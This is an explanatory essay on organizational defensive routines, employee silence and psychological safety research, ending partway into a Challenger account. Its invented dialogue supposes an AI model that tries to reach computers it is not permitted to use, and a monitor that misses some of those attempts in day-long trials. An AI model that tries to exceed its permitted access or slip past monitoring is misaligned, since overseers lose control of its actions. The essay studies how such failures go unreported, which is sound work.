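# Organizational Defensive Routines and Undiscussable Catastrophic Risk in Technology Firms

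## What a defensive routine is and how a subject becomes undiscussable

A defensive routine is a policy or habit that spares people in an organization embarrassment or threat, and so keeps them from finding and removing its cause. The management scholar Chris Argyris developed the idea, much of it with Donald Schön. He wanted to know why companies staffed by able people persist in errors that many of those people can see. In *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, Argyris (1982) recalled a company whose managers "rounded out" the sentences in their reports, partly to avoid upsetting top management and partly to protect themselves. The company lost millions of dollars to an error that lower-level managers had known about for several years, and it later closed major facilities.

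In some technology firms an error of this kind can kill people. Firms that fly spacecraft, build airliners or release AI models act on safety claims, which are statements that a product or system is safe enough for a particular decision, such as a launch or a release. The people best placed to dispute such a claim often work for the firm that makes it, so if they raise a doubt they may lose their job, pay, equity, a promotion, access to work or their reputation in the industry. A subject is undiscussable when people know about it and have reason to raise it, but do not raise it where it could change a decision, even if they talk about it freely at lunch.

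### Four rules that nobody announces

Argyris and Schön (1996), in *Organizational Learning II*, reduced the logic of every defensive routine to four rules, which run roughly as follows:

1. Send a message that contradicts itself.
2. Behave as if it did not.
3. Make the contradiction undiscussable.
4. Make the fact that it is undiscussable undiscussable too.

In one example, a chief executive urges subordinates to innovate and take risks, and adds that of course he expects them to "keep out of trouble". He gives both instructions without hesitating, because hesitation would look like weakness, and he does not ask whether anyone finds them inconsistent. Nobody forbids subordinates to raise the inconsistency, so an investigator would later find no order to keep quiet. But a subordinate who asks which instruction counts implies that the boss contradicts himself, and one who asks why the group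 never discusses the matter implies that everyone in the room is pretending. So the subordinates decide privately which instruction to follow.

An ordinary taboo stops at the third rule. People can still say "we don't talk about that here", and a newcomer can ask why. Argyris named the further step in the title of a 1980 article, *Making the Undiscussable and Its Undiscussability Discussable*. The essay *When honesty seems impossible* paraphrases the article as saying that people accept that truth is a good idea until the information becomes threatening, and then they hide it and act as if they were hiding nothing. The essay applies this to Robodebt, an unlawful Australian government scheme for recovering welfare debts. Officials' critical views had not adequately reached ministers, and the government eventually waived A$1.7 billion of debt.

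### Why the loop seals itself

In strategy+business' *An Interview with Chris Argyris*, Argyris described what happens when a manager is unhappy with an employee's work and expects him to take criticism badly. The manager raises the subject in a roundabout way. The employee senses that the boss is holding something back, but doesn't say so and becomes guarded. The manager notices this and concludes that he was right to be cautious. His belief about the employee led to the behavior that seemed to confirm it, and because he never stated the belief, the employee never had a chance to correct it.

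Subordinates told Argyris that disagreeing with the boss would cost them their jobs. When he asked how they knew, they said they had tested the idea, but only in their heads, and that he should trust them because they knew the boss. Argyris called this self-referential logic, in which people test a claim with the same reasoning that produced it.

The loop can form between departments with even less ill will. Robert Putnam, a consultant who wrote a book with Argyris, mapped one such case in *Unlocking Organizational Routines That Prevent Learning*, an article in The Systems Thinker. A division wants to be sure of meeting its forecast, so it overstates expected costs or understates expected revenue. It cannot admit to the padding because it is supposed to give headquarters an accurate number. Headquarters knows that divisions pad their forecasts, so it presses for better figures. When the division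 gives up a little of the padding, headquarters concludes that pressing works, and the division concludes that it needs more padding next year. Everyone involved knows this is happening, and many of them dislike it. Putnam also described a chief executive who told employees that the company had no budget for pay rises, although senior management set one every year and sent managers' recommendations back until they fitted it. Putnam acknowledged that the chief executive may not have known this.

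Argyris thought that these people's skill at their jobs was part of the trouble. *Skilled Incompetence* (Argyris, 1986) describes managers who pride themselves on avoiding conflict. He called them skilled because they do it as automatically as riding a bicycle, and incompetent because it produces results they never intended. Caring for a colleague comes to mean telling him what he wants to hear, and strength comes to mean staying in control and hiding any doubt. Argyris and Schön argue that people with a strong conscience then face a double bind, because the routine spreads if they leave it alone and they get into trouble if they discuss it. Such people often end up protecting the routine they would like to be rid of and advising newcomers to be careful.

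### Model I, Model II and the two loops

Argyris and Schön explained this behaviour by distinguishing a person's espoused theory, which is what they say guides their conduct, from their theory-in-use, which is the set of rules an observer would infer from what they actually do. People usually confuse the two. Argyris and Schön found that almost everyone has a similar theory-in-use when embarrassed or threatened, and they named it Model I. People following Model I try to achieve their purpose as they define it, to win, to hide negative feelings and to appear rational. They therefore control the conversation alone, speak in abstractions that others cannot check, and withhold whatever might hurt someone, including themselves.

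Model II instead aims for valid information, free and informed choice, and enough personal commitment to the choice that people will monitor how it turns out. People using it still argue for their positions, but they state their evidence and reasoning and ask others to find faults. Argyris insisted that Model II was not simply the opposite of Model I, because the opposite would have people withhold their views altogether. He also warned that people can learn Model II's phrases and still use them to win.

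The difference matters because it affects which errors an organization can correct. In single-loop learning, people fix an error by changing what they do while keeping the same goals and standards. Argyris and Schön compared this to a thermostat, which switches the heat on and off to hold a set temperature. A factory does the same when it changes its production methods after inspectors find a defect. In double-loop learning, people correct the error by revising the goals or assumptions behind the action, which would be like changing the thermostat's setting. Model I allows single-loop learning but tends to block double-loop learning, because questioning a goal usually means questioning the person who set it, in public and at the risk of being wrong.

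Argyris's best-known demonstration used a short case about a senior executive, Y, who must tell an older officer, X, that his performance has fallen below standard. Participants read what Y said, judged how well he had done, and wrote out what they would say to him about it. One group, the 15 top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation, found Y blunt, controlling and insensitive to X's feelings. In their scripts, five of them told Y so bluntly, and the other ten "eased in" with leading questions meant to bring Y to a conclusion they had already reached. All 15 were doing to Y what they had advised him not to do to X. When Argyris pointed this out, one executive answered that nobody would actually say these things to Y. Another smiled and added that "we're too smart to say what we think". Argyris reported the same result from 27 groups with slightly under 1,000 participants.

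### A worked dialogue

The scripts followed a format that Argyris used throughout his career. The writer puts the conversation in the right-hand column and whatever he or she thought or felt but did not say in the left. The example below is invented. An AI company plans to release a model on Thursday. Its release memo claims that monitoring software will stop the model whenever it tries to reach computers it has no permission to use. The evidence is 40 one-hour trials in which the monitor caught every attempt. An evaluator has since repeated six of those trials for a full day each, and the monitor missed attempts in two of them.

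| What the evaluator thought | What they said |
|---|---|
| Two misses in six. The claim in that memo is wrong, or at any rate nobody knows that it is right. | She tells the release manager that the memo reads well and that she has "a small question about trial length". |
| He wrote that paragraph. He knows where this is going. | He says they kept the trials at an hour so that the results would be comparable with the last release. |
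| Comparable, yes, but customers will run it for days. If I push, I'm the one who moved Thursday. The last person who did that doesn't get invited to these reviews any more. | She says that makes sense, and that longer runs "might be worth a look at some point". |
| "At some point" means after the release. I think I just agreed to it. | He tells her to add it to the follow-up list, and that she should always feel free to flag anything. |
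| I could ask what happened to the last person who flagged something. I'm not going to. | She thanks him. |

Nobody lied or was rude, but the two failures, the only new evidence, never came up. The manager invited the evaluator to flag anything, although he plainly regarded the release date as fixed, and neither of them mentioned the conflict. She could not ask about it without bringing up the colleague who had disappeared from the reviews. Anyone who later reads the notes will see that she asked about trial length and received an answer.

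A subject can become undiscussable even when it is a technical question with numbers attached. This surprised Argyris and Schön, who reported that they had expected technical subjects to resist defensive routines, since two competent professionals who follow the same procedure should reach the same result. In one of their cases, a manager privately believed that a subordinate was dodging responsibility for late software, but talked to him only about compilers, debuggers and disk space. The subordinate had a technical reply to every point. The manager never asked for the test that would have settled the matter, because he did not think the real issue was technical.

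In a Model II version of her opening, the evaluator would say what she observed and explain her conclusion so that the manager could check each step: "I ran six of the forty trials for a day instead of an hour, and the monitor missed attempts in two of them. I think this means we can't make this claim for long jobs. Do you read the logs differently, and what result would make you change the memo?" If the company adjusted the monitor until it caught those two cases, it would be engaging in single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would begin when someone asked why one-hour trials had counted as evidence for week-long use, or why the company had set the date before the evaluation was over.

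### Neighbouring ideas

The dialogue helps to distinguish several related terms. Voice means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, and silence means knowingly withholding it. The evaluator did a little of both, since her question about trial length sounded like voice, but she withheld the result that made the question matter. Silence is what a person does on a particular occasion, while a defensive routine is the established pattern that makes that silence likely to happen again and awkward to notice.

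Psychological safety, a term that the management scholar Amy Edmondson made prominent, is a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks such as admitting an error or disagreeing. A defensive routine is a practice, and it can exist even when a team has psychological safety. The evaluators might trust one another completely and argue about the day-long trials all afternoon, while the routine still operates between their team and the people who decide on releases.

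The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. If the release manager had seen small monitoring failures before every previous launch, all without harm, he might sincerely regard two more as routine. The evaluator, by contrast, thinks the result is alarming but does not say so. Such silence can contribute to normalization, because past launches look untroubled in the record when nobody voiced their doubts.

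In groupthink, members of a close-knit group value agreement so highly that they stop looking for objections or suppress their own. Defensive routines can form without that closeness. In one of the main cases in *Organizational Learning II*, a chief information officer and his staff quarrelled openly in a meeting about whether the company's line managers were to blame for their own department's troubles. He privately thought the staff were behaving "like a bunch of babies" but did not say so. When asked, some of the staff could state his private opinion almost word for word, but they had not mentioned in the meeting that they knew it.

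Confidentiality is harder to distinguish from a defensive routine, because it also keeps people from speaking. A company has good reason to restrict the details of a dangerous capability or an unpatched security flaw. But the people responsible for an ordinary confidentiality rule will state and defend it, and those cleared to know the secret can argue about it among themselves, including whether it should stay secret. When cleared staff cannot do that, or when asking about the rule marks a person as disloyal, the restriction is functioning as a defensive routine, even if the company calls it confidentiality.

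### What exactly is undiscussable

A person can be candid about extinction and silent about a particular safety claim without feeling any contradiction. The evaluator in the dialogue might give a public lecture that same week on the chance that advanced AI will kill everyone. Employees of AI companies were saying such things openly by 2026. People can talk freely about the general danger of a technology in a firm where nobody will say that the monitor failed in two trials out of six, because the trial results, unlike the lecture, bear on Thursday's release and reflect on a named colleague who wrote the memo.

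Argyris saw a milder version of this gap in a man who condemned a defensive routine in general but followed it when it involved a particular boss. A consulting firm had interviewed 200 promising younger managers at a very large company, and they complained that it rewarded people for covering up interpersonal difficulties. Some of them were promoted as a result. At a later meeting, Argyris told their new boss in front of the group that his presentation was not particularly compelling. During the break, one of the most outspoken advocates of openness told Argyris privately that this had not been humane. Argyris asked what had stopped him from saying so in the meeting, and the man replied that it was the culture.

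Besides the general hazard and the particular claim, the penalty for doubting the claim can also become undiscussable. Staff may notice that a colleague who objected no longer attends the reviews. The company may have an innocent explanation, but asking for it would suggest that a manager punished someone for honesty. People therefore tend not to ask, and those who saw or heard what happened draw their own conclusions. Their silence is the chilling effect, and it does not depend on whether anyone was punished. A contract can also produce it. If a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticize the company, also forbids mentioning the clause, the fourth rule exists in writing.

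A firm may discuss one of these subjects openly but not another, so evidence about one is poor evidence about the others. A firm's willingness to hear complaints would probably not have reassured Argyris much. *Good Communication That Blocks Learning* (Argyris, 1994) argues that surveys and focus groups collect simple, single-loop information and teach employees that their part is to criticize management, without asking them to examine what they themselves do to keep a problem going.

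### How good is the evidence?

Argyris or his associates carried out the vast majority of the research on the two models, according to the reference article *Chris Argyris* on the education website infed. His material came largely from executive seminars and from companies that had hired him as a consultant. Argyris and Schön said that close to 99 percent of people use Model I when threatened or embarrassed, and that where people used it, they had never observed consequences opposite to the ones they predicted. Such uniform results could mean that they had found something very deep in human conduct, or that their method could not have found anything else.

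Argyris's own instructions give some grounds for the second reading. He told readers who were writing up a conversation not to worry about remembering it accurately, because if the theory was correct they could write nothing inconsistent with their theory-in-use. An inaccurate memory would then confirm the theory just as well as an accurate one. On his account, people who spoke in the Model II manner might also be practising a disguised Model I. And the fourth rule predicts that a company's staff will deny that any subject is off limits, which staff in an open company would also do.

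In *Chic, Mystique, and Misconception*, Raanan Lipshitz (2000) judged the influence of Argyris and Schön to be superficial. He blamed their focus on parts of organizational learning that are important and attractive but hard to realize, which left more feasible lessons in their work unnoticed. Argyris himself judged social science by whether people could act on it. In an essay in *Organizational Behavior* on producing usable knowledge, he cited a reviewer's warning that the breach between social scientists and citizens was widening because citizens could not apply what the scientists produced. He thought his own work passed this test. He wrote that learning Model II takes about as long as learning to play a decent game of tennis, and he told *strategy+business* that he had gone from teaching groups of 20 to groups of 100.

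Argyris has a better answer to the charge that nothing could refute him, a scoring method he described in the same interview. A listener takes a recording of a meeting and marks every point at which someone advocates a position, evaluates a person or a piece of work, or attributes a motive. For each one, the listener notes whether the speaker gave an illustration, invited questions and encouraged a test. Two strangers could score the same recording separately and compare their counts, and the results could contradict the theory. Argyris used recordings to decide whether top managers had changed before he moved to the level below. This is a weaker test than having independent researchers score meetings at companies that were never his clients.

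Later work has mostly described defensive routines rather than measured them. *Defensive routines in organization's learning* (Kääpä, 2009), a master's thesis from Finland, identified situations in which the routines had a strong influence and found that people at different levels viewed the organization and its problems differently. *Improving Executive Group Decision Making With a Focus on Undiscussables*, a corporate facilitator's study of executive teams, concluded that understanding of the subject had not grown significantly since Argyris coined the term. The four rules are therefore best treated as an account of a mechanism that many managers recognize when they see it described, and the 99 percent figure deserves much less weight.

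The theory's treatment of fear may be its weakest part when applied to a firm with dangerous products. When subordinates said that they could not contradict the boss, Argyris fairly asked them, "What's the data that you should be fearful?" Often they had none. But an employee can get that data only by speaking up, and if the fear is correct, the employee will lose a job or a large holding of shares. Argyris and Schön did list incentives among the structures that shape an organization's capacity to learn, but in practice Argyris focused mostly on how people reason and talk. He regarded open-plan offices and policies of openness as helpful but "highly limited" once an issue became threatening. He may well have been right about open-plan offices, but the evaluator with two failed trials may have good reason to fear mentioning them, even with the skill to do so. Silence did not protect the chief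 information officer in *Organizational Learning II*, who kept his opinions to himself for the sake of a constructive discussion and was eventually fired.

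## What studies of silence and psychological safety have measured

Amy Edmondson found that silence varied a great deal, even within one hospital. Nurses on one team routinely told their manager about drug errors, while nurses elsewhere in the hospital kept them to themselves. Much of the research since then has tried to explain such differences. Argyris's theory leaves little room for them, because he reported that close to 99 percent of people turn defensive in the same way when they feel threatened.

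### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

In the early 1990s, Edmondson expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, describes how she tested this in eight units picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about leadership and working relationships, and 159 of the 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists replied.

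The investigators found 2.3 errors per thousand patient days in one unit and 23.7 in another. Members of units with higher error rates tended to think better of their nurse manager. A unit's error rate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with its rating of the manager's coaching and 0.76 with members' ratings of how well their unit performed, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

The higher error rates in units with better managers could mean that good management harmed patients, or that the rates partly reflected how willing staff were to report errors. Edmondson had several grounds for the second explanation. The relationship became slightly stronger when she adjusted for how ill the patients were. The manager's coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them, but the correlation was 0.31, and not statistically significant,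 for errors that chart review had also found. Harm that involved no human error showed no relationship with leadership. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

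But eight units is a very small sample, and the two survey measures closest to Edmondson's explanation gave it only weak support. A score for willingness to report errors correlated with the error rate at 0.55, and a question about whether the unit held mistakes against people correlated at 0.44, but neither correlation was statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected, so she could only speculate that the open units were safer. A later survey of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals gives that speculation some support. HealthLeaders reported that nurses who felt safe admitting mistakes to their supervisors were more likely to report them, and that this led to a lower overall error rate.

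The same ambiguity arises in technology firms as in hospitals. When nobody objects at a release review, the reviewers may have found no problems or may have kept their concerns to themselves, and the minutes will look the same in either case.

### Seven statements about a team

In the hospital paper Edmondson did not yet use the term "psychological safety". Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, gave it a definition and a scale. She studied an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees, where 427 members of 51 teams completed her survey. They rated seven statements about their team from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", including these three:

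- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."
- "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help."

Agreement with the first and third lowers the score. Members of the same team tended to give similar answers, and about 39 percent of the variation in scores was between teams. This is good evidence that the scale measures something about the team and not only the person.

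Edmondson compared the psychological safety scores with what she called learning behaviour, which includes asking for feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. Safety correlated at 0.80 with members' own reports of learning behaviour. That figure could partly reflect members' general cheerfulness influencing both sets of answers, so she also asked managers outside each team who received its work to rate its learning and performance. Safety correlated at 0.60 with their ratings of learning and 0.47 with their ratings of performance. Safety seemed to improve performance through learning, because when Edmondson put both in the same regression, only learning still predicted performance. Safety also predicted learning better than did members' confidence that their team could do its job.

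Frazier and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension*, pooled 136 independent samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. They found that psychological safety was associated with more information sharing, more learning and better performance, and that it helped predict performance even after they controlled for people's engagement and their relationships with their leaders. Edmondson and Derrick Bransby (2023), in *Psychological Safety Comes of Age*, sorted the newer literature into work on getting things done, learning, the experience of work, and leadership. They concluded that psychological safety matters for learning and performance in changing conditions. The pooled results make it unlikely that Edmondson's finding at one furniture company was a fluke, but a meta-analysis of surveys taken at a single moment cannot show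 whether safety makes teams perform well or success makes them feel safe.

### What people keep from their bosses

The scale measures a climate and does not identify what people leave unsaid. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) asked about that directly in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewing 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, new media, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, all recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

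They most often avoided discussing the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned. Thirty-five percent mentioned problems with the organization's processes or performance, and one man at a not-for-profit said his colleagues generally kept quiet about "holes in the research process". Twenty percent mentioned ethical or fairness issues. Most of those who could speak about only some things said they could discuss a particular task or project but not wider concerns about the organization.

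Whether people can raise a problem probably depends on whom it embarrasses. This would reconcile that finding with section one's AI company, where an evaluator could lecture on extinction but could not mention two failed trials. Neither a bug in one's own project nor human extinction embarrasses anyone senior. The failed trials would reflect on a named manager's competence, and the interviewees most often avoided discussing the competence of a colleague or boss.

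James Detert and Edmondson looked for the rules people follow in deciding what to leave out. They interviewed more than 230 employees, at every level of a large multinational high-tech company, about times when they had and had not spoken up. As Edmondson recalled in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, people were holding back ideas for improvement as well as bad news. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, followed the interviews with three further studies, in which they checked whether the same beliefs turned up more widely and built survey measures for five of them. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five, which in plain words are:

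1. The boss will take criticism of a practice as criticism of himself.
2. Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
3. Don't go over the boss's head.
4. Don't embarrass the boss.
5. Speaking up will hurt your career.

People who held these beliefs were more likely to stay silent, even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for the usual explanations. Often they did not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the study's observation that some felt only "a sense of inappropriateness" about speaking.

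The rule about solid data is reasonable advice in an ordinary office, but it deserves particular attention in a firm with dangerous products. The evaluator with two misses in six trials does not have solid data, and she would need many more day-long runs to get it. If an accident is rare enough, there may be no solid data until after it has happened.

Detert and Edmondson thought people learn these rules early, from parents, teachers and coaches. If that were the whole explanation, employers could do little about them. But Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organizations and found that colleagues tended to share the same beliefs, both within teams and within whole organizations. These shared beliefs helped explain people's motives for silence, even after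 accounting for their views of their manager's openness and the organization's general climate. The study did not follow anyone over time, but its results suggest that a team may keep following the old rules even under an approachable new manager.

### Fear and futility

People who keep quiet tend to give one of two reasons, that speaking would cost them something or that it would change nothing. Knoll and colleagues cite a range of studies and reviews in which vulnerability and futility are the most important reasons for silence. The interviews by Milliken and colleagues give an idea of how common each was, although most people gave more than one reason:

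| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |

Formal punishment ranks surprisingly low among employees' reasons for staying silent. One consultant said that she worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family". Milliken and colleagues speculate that exclusion could itself do serious damage to a career. Once people have labelled a colleague a troublemaker, they may trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She then struggles to get the information and help her job requires, her work gets worse, and her career suffers for what looks like an ordinary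 reason, even if nobody decided to punish her.

Argyris used to ask frightened subordinates what data supported their fears, and Ethan Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) provides some. Managers rated employees who challenged the way things were done as worse performers than employees who spoke in support of it. They were also less inclined to endorse the challengers' ideas, partly because they saw challengers as more threatening and less loyal. Burris found the same effect in experiments where he controlled what the employee said, which addresses the possibility that challengers in real workplaces were actually worse at their jobs. Performance ratings feed into pay and promotion, so these results give some support to the fifth belief on Detert and Edmondson's list, at least for people who challenge. People who make supportive suggestions seem to face much less risk.

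Some people stay silent because they expect reporting to change nothing, a motive that is perhaps easier to overlook than fear. In *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals*, a nurse recalled reporting an error once or twice and never learning what the administration had done about it. Nobody had threatened her. Promising immunity to nurses like her would not address their reason for silence, but responding to their earlier reports might encourage more. For someone who expects to be listened to and then ostracized, protection might help where a response would not.

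A lack of power may give some people both reasons for silence, because a junior employee is easier to punish and easier to ignore. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that a sense of powerlessness played a key part in silence in these studies. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* reports that Detert, Burris and David Harrison surveyed 439 full-time employees and found no statistical difference in withholding by gender, education or income.

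### Fear at two levels of Nokia

Most of these studies pool people from many workplaces, so they cannot follow a piece of bad news through one company. The closest study of silence in a technology firm, Timo Vuori and Quy Huy's *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), does follow bad news through one company. It uses 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to examine how Nokia lost the smartphone market between 2005 and 2010.

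Vuori and Huy found that top and middle managers were both afraid, but of different things. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders. They knew that Symbian, Nokia's operating system, was falling behind Apple's and that a replacement would take years. They were reluctant to admit this publicly because investors, suppliers and customers might leave. So they pressed middle managers for faster results without telling them how serious the threat was.

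Nokia's middle managers mostly feared their superiors and each other. They had seen executives lose their tempers, and they worried about losing status or their jobs, so they promised what the executives wanted and passed on little bad news. One interviewee remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the data points on a chart before it went to senior executives. When another suggested that a colleague challenge a decision, the colleague replied that he had a family and small children. The top managers came to believe that Nokia's software was in better shape than it was, which made their demands seem reasonable, and they put too little into the long-term work that might have saved it.

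Everyone at Nokia could talk about the iPhone, but executives did not hear doubts about particular claims, such as whether a piece of software would be ready by the promised date and do what the company needed. More pressure on middle managers made those claims less reliable just as executives were relying on them more.

The interviews took place after Nokia had failed, when middle managers had good reason to remember their bosses as frightening and their own silence as forced. The study also had no comparison company. Many firms with bad-tempered executives make good software, and Nokia might have lost to Apple even if its staff had been entirely candid. Still, people from both levels described the same gap between what engineers knew and what executives believed, which is hard to explain as self-justification alone.

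### When everyone waits for someone else

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken imagine a company whose chief executive has no clothes. Everyone can see it, and staff discuss it behind closed doors, but nobody tells him. Similarly, of the 34 people in the 2003 interviews who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the issue and felt unable to raise it. The volunteer's dilemma, a simple game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, gives a reason why a problem may be no more likely to come out when many people know about it.

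Suppose n people know about a problem, and each gains b if at least one of them speaks. Anyone who speaks loses c, which is less than b. Each person would therefore rather speak than let the problem go unreported, but would prefer that someone else speak. They choose at the same time and cannot coordinate.

Let q be the probability that any one person stays silent. A person who speaks gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b unless all the other n − 1 people are silent too, so the expected gain is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone uses the same q, the two options must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better one. Setting them equal gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n people stay silent is qⁿ, or

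(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the harm to a person from speaking is half the benefit each person gets when someone speaks, two people who know of the problem will both stay silent a quarter of the time. With ten people, each speaks about 7 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to about 46 percent.

| People who know | c/b = 0.25 | c/b = 0.5 | c/b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
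| 10 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

As the group grows, the chance of total silence approaches c/b. In this model, telling more people about a problem therefore doesn't help, but reducing the cost of speaking does. With ten people, reducing the cost from 0.5 to 0.25 of the benefit lowers the chance of silence from 0.46 to 0.21. The game also has equilibria in which one person always speaks and the others never do. A firm might reach one of these by making a named person responsible for objecting.

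The model assumes that one person speaking up always solves the problem, so it leaves out futility, but futility is easy to add. Suppose management acts on a warning only with probability s, however many people give it. The expected benefit falls from b to sb, and c/(sb) replaces c/b. With ten people, c/b at 0.5 and s at 0.6, the chance that nobody speaks rises from 0.46 to about 0.82. If s falls to 0.5, the expected benefit no longer exceeds c, and everyone stays silent. Fear and futility therefore strengthen each other's effect on silence, and people who would speak despite their fear if management were likely to act may stay silent when it is not.

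The model leaves out much else. Real colleagues can agree to speak up together, which may lower c for each of them and make the warning harder to dismiss. Some have a new job lined up or a strong conscience, so c differs from person to person. People are often unsure whether there is a problem at all, and they may take their colleagues' silence as evidence that there isn't. And b includes only what the staff themselves gain, while most of the harm from a crashed airliner or a dangerous AI model falls on other people.

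In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but the drop was smaller than the model's equilibrium predicts, so cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew. This supports the model's claim that people hold back in larger groups but casts doubt on its claim that larger groups are more likely to stay completely silent, at least when players risk small sums and not their careers.

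### How far the measurements reach

Nearly all of this research relies on what people report about themselves. This is a problem when studying silence, especially if Detert and Edmondson are right that some silence feels like ordinary good manners, because a person who never thought of speaking will not remember having kept quiet. Outside observers partly address this. Edmondson used outside ratings in the furniture company, and the second researcher in the hospitals worked without knowing the other results. But the outside raters in the furniture study could hardly tell a team's learning from its performance, so Edmondson avoided analyses that depended on separating the two in their ratings.

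Experiments such as Burris's help establish cause and effect, but most of the evidence on psychological safety is correlational. Edmondson said that her survey could not demonstrate causation, and she called her findings on what produces safety tentative. She also thought that safety and risk-taking probably influence each other, since a team that takes a risk and escapes punishment will feel safer next time.

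A more serious difficulty for firms like Boeing or OpenAI is that researchers usually measure psychological safety inside a team, while people above the team decide whether to launch or release. In *Secret Errors Kill* (Harvard Magazine, 2001), Edmondson said the differences she saw were "very much a local phenomenon", typical of groups of four to 20 people, rather than an effect of organizational culture. In one product development team at the furniture company, some members wanted to carry out an assignment from management without questioning it because, a colleague said, they were worried about "getting their hands slapped" by people outside the team.

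Knoll and colleagues offer a partial reply, since they found shared beliefs about speaking up across whole organizations as well as within teams. But Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey (2025) write in *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* that the term does not mean job security. That clarification is fair, and it means we can learn little from a good score about whether an employee who blocks a release will still have a job in a year.

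In *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli (2023) found that performance on routine tasks improved with psychological safety only up to a point and then declined. They argue that people in very safe teams may spend time on experiments and discussion when the job calls for doing a known task well. The decline was weaker where team members held one another accountable for results.

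This is less damaging to Edmondson's theory than it may seem. She wrote in 1999 that learning behaviour takes time and might reduce efficiency in highly routine work. She has also argued, in HR Magazine, that psychological safety and performance standards are separate dimensions. She places a team with high safety and low standards in a "comfort zone", and a team with high safety and high standards in a "learning zone". The finding on accountability fits that distinction quite well. A critic could fairly answer that the theory becomes hard to test if every disappointing result can be blamed on low standards. The dispute has fairly narrow relevance to safety work, which is only partly routine. Running the same trial in the same way forty times is routine, and improvising would spoil the comparison, but deciding whether forty one-hour trials support a claim about week-long use is not routine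 at all.

None of these studies had a catastrophe as its outcome, and it is hard to see how one could. Edmondson could study drug errors because they were frequent enough to give each unit a rate. If one firm in a thousand has a catastrophe each year, a researcher who followed 50 firms for ten years would expect an average of 0.5 catastrophes, too few to compare open firms with closed ones. Near misses and internal reports are common enough to count, and firms that handle small errors well are probably better placed to prevent large ones. But the number of reports depends on how safe people feel making them, which is the problem Edmondson met in the hospitals.

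## NASA: Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. Catastrophes are too rare to study through surveys of workplace silence, but investigators reconstructed these two from testimony, memos and emails, which show who doubted the shuttle's safety and whom they told. The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers argued against it for hours with managers who could have stopped it, but the managers decided to go ahead.

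### The joint and its rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. The segments met at "field joints", where the rim of one slotted into a groove in the next and two rubber O-rings around the booster sealed the gap. When the motor ignited, gas pressure was meant to push the primary ring into the gap and close it within a fraction of a second, with the secondary ring as a backup. But tests in 1977 showed that the same pressure bent the metal parts apart, so the gap widened just as the rings had to seal it, and the secondary could lose contact. The rings therefore had to spring back quickly to keep the joint sealed, but rubber springs back more slowly when cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring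 to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

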